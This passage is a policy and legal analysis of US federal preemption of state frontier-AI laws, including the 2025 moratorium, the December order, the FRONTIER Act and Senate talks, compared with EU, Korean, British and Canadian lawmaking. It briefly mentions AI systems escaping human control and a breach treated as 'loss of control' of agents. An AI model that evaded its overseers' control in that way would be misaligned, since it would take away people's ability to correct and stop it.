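Preemption can also be implied, when a statute doesn't expressly override a state law but leaves no room for it. Sometimes Congress has regulated a whole subject so thoroughly that the states have nothing left to decide. Nuclear safety is the usual example, although in 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. In other cases the two laws conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law would frustrate what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected an injured driver's claim that her car should have had an airbag, because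 federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. It did so even though the federal statute had a clause preserving ordinary lawsuits.

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A federal ceiling stops them from requiring more. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms protect minors, would set a floor. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* thought lawmakers might have realized how hard it would be to impose a ceiling on a subject where states had already passed so many laws.

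An executive order can't override state law by itself. The Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and regulations authorized by statute can, but a president's order only instructs federal officials. In 2005 George W. Bush told state courts to review the cases of certain Mexican citizens on death row, as an international court had required. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president's memorandum did not bind the state.

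### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It made an exception for laws that supported AI, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The moratorium required nothing of developers. No state had a frontier-model law yet, so in practice it threatened AI laws on other subjects, such as Colorado's on discrimination.

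The moratorium might also have been vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Supporters could have replied that the moratorium gave companies a right to be free of state rules, which is how the Court explains the federal law that bars states from regulating airline fares.

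The sponsors used a budget bill because senators can't filibuster one. Senate rules limit such bills to spending and revenue, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

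That result overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed, and he kept looking for another way to override state laws.

### The defense bill and the December order

Republicans next turned to Congress's annual defense bill. On 19 November 2025 they were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Early in December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill wasn't the best place for the language, and Congress passed the bill that month without it.

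Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws, and agencies to consider withholding some broadband money and other grants from the states that passed them. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to explore whether their existing powers could override state laws, and asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law, but it placed no requirements on developers.

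The order exempts state laws on child safety, on data centers and other AI infrastructure, and on a state's own purchase and use of AI, but only from the federal law that the advisers were to draft. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

Without a federal statute on frontier models, the task force has few legal grounds for challenging state laws. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that preemption requires a constitutional text or a federal statute. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but that argument is hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where Congress had not legislated, the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012),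 it had ruled against a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk, because the federal law on slaughterhouses had a preemption clause.

A First Amendment challenge may be a bigger threat to the frontier-model laws, since they force companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain content. A safety framework is closer to ordinary product disclosure than those reports were, but developers could still argue that the laws violate free speech.

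The challenge to Colorado's 2024 law is the main test so far, but the state replaced the law before a court could decide whether a state may regulate AI in this way. As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have struck down any of the three frontier-model laws.

### The White House asks Congress

In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI in policing and schools. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt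 states*.

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, struggled for months to find a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose cyber abilities alarmed her.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as the state laws already require. Every six months they would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to report critical safety incidents to the government's AI testing center within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

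In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's staff described the state frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft's text doesn't make that distinction. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules.

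Some commentators thought the clause would override only the three frontier-model laws, but Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI risk, argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that a court would probably read it more broadly. The clause's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing federal statute. It is narrower than "relating to", which covers almost any connection, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the forbidden subject. Judges tend to ask what a state law does in practice, as they did in the slaughterhouse case, where California's ban on sales worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

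On that reading, the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on disclosing training data and Colorado's new AI law. It might also displace state rules on chatbots for children where a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would also block whatever the states might pass from 2027 to 2029.

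The draft also left unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the auditor's advice. It protected employees who reported violations of federal law but not those who reported serious dangers that were legal, the gap William Saunders had described to the Senate in 2024.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all found something to oppose in the draft bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a federal maximum. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

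### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was shorter than the June draft and focused on catastrophic risk. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in a year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
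| Outside review | Licensed verifier every six months | Audit every year; above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed verifier as well |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Attorneys general could seek an injunction | Commerce secretary could suspend the model |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for reports of lawbreaking | None |
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
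| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |

Counting AI spending would include companies that spend billions on training before they have much to sell. The verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a harder question than the one in the Illinois audit. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

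If the secretary provisionally ordered a model suspended, its developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of the order. The secretary would have to justify the order and decide within 30 days, and a court could later review a final order. A suspension would also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Anyone who willfully defied a suspension could go to prison for up to ten years.

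The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the only procedure any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock objected that Anthropic got no due process when the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 in June. Under the act, a developer could ask a court to throw out such an action, though a president who wanted to avoid the procedure might cite some other reason.

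The FRONTIER Act would also fix the flaw that left the Hugging Face breach outside California's reporting rules, because it lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if nobody is harmed. The sponsors introduced the bill in the week OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, which Lori Trahan's office called "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach under the bill. But the bill never defines loss of control, and a company could argue that it had regained control by shutting the agents down.

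The bill's narrower preemption won over some critics. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, and enforce consumer, privacy and criminal law. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected to the June clause but now backed the bill, according to Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted critical changes, according to its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

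The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's ban on state rules as matched to the subjects the bill regulates, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. But the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. A state therefore could not require a catastrophic-risk report from the maker of a small, specialized biology model, and the federal government would not require one either.

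The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the government could not use regulation to cover smaller models as developers find ways to get more ability from less computing power. Gavin Newsom objected to California's first bill on the grounds that a smaller model might be just as dangerous. His objection applies more strongly here, because California can at least amend its own law.

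Some state powers seem to survive. The bill's list of subjects that states may not regulate leaves out whistleblower protection, liability for harm and the ability to shut a model down, so a state could perhaps revive the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed. But *Geier* suggests a court might still strike down that requirement for interfering with the commerce secretary's power to suspend models. The bill also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". If it covers only laws passed after the federal one, the three state laws would survive, which the sponsors plainly do not intend.

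### The Senate's version

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a different bill with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two Senate aides described its terms to Reuters in September. Companies with the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

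A duty of care can be stronger than the states' duty to publish a plan and follow it, because it could let the government object to the plan itself. But Stan reported that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the senators had not published a text. They disagreed most about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The talks stalled at the end of September.

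### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The federal requirements, which were a maximum in the earlier version, would become a nationwide minimum that states could exceed.

Under a federal floor, California could keep and tighten its law, and Illinois could keep its audit. A developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government and Illinois on different deadlines. If Illinois copied the clauses on federal incident reports that California and New York already have, a floor could give companies much of the uniformity they want without taking any power from the states.

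The revision also removes Obernolte's main reason for negotiating. He presented the July bill as a way to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to his office. Unpassed bills lapse in early January, so Trahan will have to find sponsors again anyway. A federal floor will probably attract Democrats more easily than Republicans.

### One rule or fifty?

The most common argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with different state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported both House bills, warned against the country regulating itself into falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". For frontier models the cost is small, because the few large companies with the main duties can afford to file three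 sets of similar forms.

The patchwork of state laws is a more serious problem for a small business that sells hiring software in many states, but the FRONTIER Act would not override state laws on hiring software. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against preemption broad enough to save companies much money. Narrower preemption might pass, but it would save them little.

The White House has a point about interstate commerce, since a California rule on AI affects customers in Ohio. But state rules on pork, cars and many other products also affect customers in other states. Congress clearly has the power to set a national rule for such products, but that doesn't settle whether it should forbid states to add their own requirements.

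National security is a better reason for federal action. Bullock argues that if AI becomes as dangerous as some expect within the next ten years, only the federal government will have the expertise, money and legal authority to respond, and that it can't build those in a few months. State oversight is already limited. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare, general framework. California can't require a better one, but a federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could.

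Defenders of state authority can accept this argument, because it supports a strong federal law and applies equally to one that sets a minimum states may exceed. They object to losing state laws before an equivalent exists. The 2025 moratorium would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, put the principle well when he said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The July bill comes close to meeting that test for the largest developers. It adds no protections for whistleblowers but leaves the state ones in place.

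The states also claim to be useful places to experiment. Adam Thierer, who testified for preemption at a House hearing in September 2025, thought fifty experiments on a national industry would do more harm than good, and suggested either a general moratorium or preemption limited to particular subjects such as frontier models. The evidence favors the states here, although three nearly identical state laws are a small experiment. The June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law, and Illinois enacted an outside audit requirement before any federal bill containing one had left committee. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers like those in the federal bills.

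Local accountability is harder to measure. Carson argues that state lawmakers have protected families and communities from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings made a similar case to the House in September 2025, supporting federal standards for privacy and consumer protection but wanting states to keep their own. Someone harmed by a chatbot is much more likely to reach a state legislator than a member of the Senate Commerce Committee. But a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not stay within one state, so this argument is stronger for child safety than for biological weapons.

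The two sides differ most over what happens after a federal law passes. Supporters of a ceiling expect Congress and the Commerce Department to keep it up to date. Bullock fears that a ceiling set in 2026 could stay in place indefinitely while models became far more capable, because Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws. The June draft addressed this with a three-year limit, after which the states would have regained their powers automatically. The July bill dropped the limit, so a state that wanted to respond to a new danger would have to wait for Congress to act again.

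## How have parliaments outside the United States responded?

Like Congress, the British and Canadian parliaments have heard warnings about AI but passed no binding rules for developers of frontier models, although governments in both countries set out to write some. The European Union and South Korea both passed such rules before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### The European Union: late additions to an old bill

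The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft banned a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most software alone. Because it regulated AI by use, it had no clear place for a model that could do thousands of different things.

Two bodies have to agree on an EU law: the elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit. They were still working on the act when ChatGPT arrived, so they could add to it. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, Parliament voted for duties on the developers of general-purpose models. (Altman liked this draft much less than his own proposal. In May he had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, and two days later he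 said it had no plans to go.)

France, Germany and Italy nearly undid Parliament's work that November by proposing that developers write their own codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American companies. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, but it takes at least four to block a law in the Council. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Parliament passed the final text by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the act entered into force on 1 August.

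The model rules have applied since August 2025 to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must document how it built and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The heavier duties cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models don't need permission to release them, but they must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

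A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must show another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the AI Office would be more likely than California's emergency office to receive a report of a breach like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the act covered that breach, because the act applies to models that a company has put on the market and one of the models involved was unreleased.

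The Commission could not enforce the model rules for their first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit is whichever figure is larger, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

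The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office still acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. By October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

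While these powers were taking effect, the EU was postponing much of the rest of the act. The duties on high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a single bill amending several laws, and Parliament adopted the part on AI in June 2026. That part moved most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

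The omnibus also simplified the rules for smaller organizations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes. Sexual deepfakes were also the subject the US Congress found easiest to agree on. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus changed little except the dates. In her view, Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

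The omnibus did not delay the rules for AI models, which the EU added in a hurry after ChatGPT's release. The EU is therefore enforcing those rules, while the core of the 2021 proposal does not yet apply.

### South Korea: a broad law with small fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law. A political crisis doesn't always stop a legislature from passing a technology law. The bill was ready by then because members had been introducing AI bills for years and a committee had merged 19 of them into one.

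The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and regulates "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring. One article requires any developer whose system exceeds a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added further conditions, so few systems are likely to qualify.

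| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the strictest model duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with further conditions |
| Incidents | Developer reports serious ones to the AI Office | Developer runs its own system for handling them and reports on it to the ministry |
| Government access | Can demand information and evaluate the model | Can investigate suspected violations |
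| Power to intervene | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The Korean fine is trivial for any company able to train such a model, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Compliance will therefore depend mostly on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

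Bordoloi (2026), in *South Korea Passes World's First AI Laws*, worried that the act could stifle AI development. Complaints since then have been more about vagueness. In November, 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* for ZDNet Korea, described criticism that the act doesn't make clear who owes which duties. Critics also said it lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident, and for compensating the victims. Paul Ohm described this gap to the US Senate in September, and South Korea's general AI law has not closed it.

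The South Korean government added national ethics principles in August 2026, with three core values and seven guidelines. The principles have no legal force, and experts interviewed for *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) said they amounted to a broad declaration of values.

### Britain: a promise without a bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's program for Parliament, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. That wording did not commit ministers to introducing a bill. According to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, the background notes,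 which list the bills, included none on AI.

British ministers had hoped to publish an AI bill around the end of 2024, but it slipped repeatedly. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the government had delayed it partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By the summer, ministers were talking about a wider bill that would also settle a dispute over copyright, which meant waiting for another session of Parliament. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, promised bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition but none on AI (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

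Parliament, meanwhile, kept returning to the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses had backed a call organized by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That month the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed secured a debate on AI safety, and the minister spent much of the reply on growth and new zones for AI infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). The Lords debated superintelligence on 29 January 2026 at the request of the Labour peer Lord Hunt. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, also began with AI's "transformative potential", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

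People who feared too much regulation also complained to ministers about the delay. In a debate on 8 January, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker who praised the previous Conservative government's record on AI said that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules while being left "in a state of flux". This is a fair objection to the promise of 2024, because companies can plan more easily for a law, or for no law, than for one that ministers keep saying they might write.

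The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from one of the field's most pessimistic experts, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people could not control a superintelligent AI. By September 2026, some parliamentarians wanted to go beyond regulation. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Alex Sobel's British proposal and its American counterpart as responses to the same fear that powerful systems would escape human control.

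#### The minister's case against a bill

At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Kanishka Narayan explained why he was not legislating, and Breese (2026) examined his reasons in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

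The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the position under English law. Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, so a developer risks a lawsuit from the owners. English law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

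The lack of data centers is a better argument, but a model trained in Texas can still be used to attack a British hospital. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same point in November, when it noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The EU had this problem too and dealt with it by regulating anyone who offers a model in its market.

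The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, adequate protection for whistleblowers, and powers to access models or halt a release. The EU's act covers several of these gaps, at least in theory. The committee also wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

Britain's strongest asset is the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities since 2023 by testing models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the access it gets through goodwill is under threat.

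#### The prime minister's warning

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that the government's AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The rise may partly reflect more attention and reporting.

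Burnham set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and developers should keep the technology out of the hands of bad actors. He wants other countries to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions no bill on frontier models.

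The statement does promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services, data centers and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has therefore made parliamentary time for duties on the organizations that AI agents might attack, but not yet for duties on the companies that build the agents. Even with an international agreement, Britain would still need a law, because a treaty has no direct force in British courts until Parliament legislates. Burnham had one advantage over the senators in Washington because his warning came from a public body with its own test results.

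### Canada: a bill that died with the session

In June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Like the Commission's proposal, the AI part dealt with risky uses, and it left most of the details to later regulations. In late 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the US Senate in July 2023, told the House of Commons industry committee early in 2024 that Canada should pass the law quickly.

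The committee got stuck on the privacy half of the bill. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament's session ended the same day, which killed every unfinished government bill. A separate AI bill might have passed before then, though critics thought the text was too vague to be worth saving.

The next government did not bring it back. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in 2025 that the country should focus less on warnings and regulation. Committees have kept collecting evidence. Their studies include one in the House of Commons on the challenges posed by AI and one in the Senate of Canada, whose page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, begins with AI's promise for the economy.

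After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Solomon, said the government was following the situation (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on safety and that he had met his foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The Canadian government, like the British one, was putting its effort into diplomacy rather than a domestic law.

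### Why two acted and two did not

Four cases are too few to isolate a single cause, but they do rule out some simple explanations.

Government control of the parliamentary timetable only partly explains whether AI laws pass. British ministers could probably have passed a frontier AI law at any time since July 2024, but their control of the timetable also let them drop the idea without a vote. The EU passed its AI Act even though the Parliament and the Council can each block a bill and 27 governments have a say. This suggests that veto points alone do not explain the American record.

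Having a bill already in progress helped much more. EU legislators had one when ChatGPT appeared, and their South Korean counterparts had 19 drafts to merge. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had a broad AI bill under way in May 2023. Canada did have one, but it died in committee before members had adopted the minister's amendments on general-purpose systems, so a pending bill did not guarantee a law. Bills already under way also keep their old design. The Commission had written its proposal for hiring software and medical devices, and the high-risk rules for these uses have proved much harder to put into effect than the rules added late.

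The location of the developers also matters. Most of the companies covered by the EU and Korean rules for the most powerful models are American, so a legislator in Brussels or Seoul could vote for strict duties without putting many local jobs at risk. The argument in November 2023 was over the two European companies that might have been affected. Britain is harder to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and ministers want that kind of investment. California is a counterexample, since it is home to most of the leading developers and still passed a law, though a mild one that they could accept.

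Regulating another country's companies invites pressure from that country's government. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Canada abandoned a tax on digital services that June after Trump broke off trade talks over it. This explanation fits the timing of the British delay better than it fits the European omnibus, since the Commission's main argument was the competitiveness of European companies, and the rules that most affect American developers survived. Uuk reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, acknowledged Washington's opposition in the autumn of 2026 and pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security.

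The US government can also cut off foreign customers' access to American models, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI adviser to South Korea's president, warned in August that such controls could return at any time and argued that the country must keep building its own models (Nam (2026), *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A government that depends on a few American companies for its best AI has a reason to enforce its AI law leniently against them, even if the law allows heavy penalties. Neither the EU nor South Korea has yet had to choose between imposing a large fine and keeping access.

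## How does the pace of lawmaking compare with the pace of model releases?

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. California's SB 53 went from introduction to its first binding duty in a year, faster than any other law on frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a dozen leading models in that year.

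### The pacing problem and its critics

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to popularize the term around 2011. He argued that new technologies were arriving faster and faster while legal institutions were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked, agencies struggled to update their rules, and courts took years. As a result, some technologies fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others under none. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models are an example of the first problem, and Congress's record on frontier safety is an example of the second. Marchant saw two possible remedies, slowing the science or speeding up the law.

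Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects that law doesn't have to respond to every invention. Old rules on contracts, fraud and injury usually apply to new products without any amendment. Trouble arises when nobody can tell how an old rule applies, or when its wording covers too much or too little. Another critic, Meg Leta Jones, dislikes the picture of technology racing ahead by itself, because laws help to determine what companies build. (Online platforms grew up under Section 230, for instance.)

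Bennett Moses's objection is the more useful one for AI because it replaces a general complaint about speed with the question of which rules no longer fit, which legislators can check.

### Months and models

A law can be slow at two stages. The enactment lag is the time from when a bill is introduced until it becomes law, and the application lag is the time from then until its duties apply.

The table compares both with the number of leading models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released. The counts include each new version of a company's flagship general model, by announcement date, but exclude small or specialized versions, updates that kept an old name, and models open only to selected customers. The three companies released 7 leading models in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A slightly different counting rule would change most of these counts by one or two.

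| Law | Enactment lag | Models released | Application lag | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | 39 months | 12 | 12 months | 7 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 8 months | 3 | 12 months | 12 |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | 4 months | 4 | 12 months for platforms | At least 13 |
| California, SB 53 | 9 months | 8 | 3 months | 4 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 9 months | 10 | 12 months, ending 1 January 2027 | Still running |
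| Colorado, SB 24-205 | 5 weeks | 1 | 21 months planned; duties never applied | None to count |

For South Korea, the count starts in May 2024, when that National Assembly's term began, because none of the 19 bills it merged could have been introduced earlier. The EU's figure of 39 months overstates the delay for its model rules, because Parliament did not vote to add them until June 2023, 14 months before the act entered into force.

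In South Korea, in New York and under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the wait after enactment was longer than the time it took to pass the law. Legislators chose these delays. They give regulators time to write guidance and companies time to prepare, but shortening them does not require overcoming a filibuster. California allowed only three months, which was reasonable because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks.

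Colorado's law has the shortest enactment lag in the table, but its main duties never applied. A short lag is therefore a poor guide to how soon a law will have any effect.

The table has no federal frontier-model law because Congress has not passed one. In the 42 months after Sam Altman first testified, the three companies released at least 30 leading models.

### How fast are the models improving?

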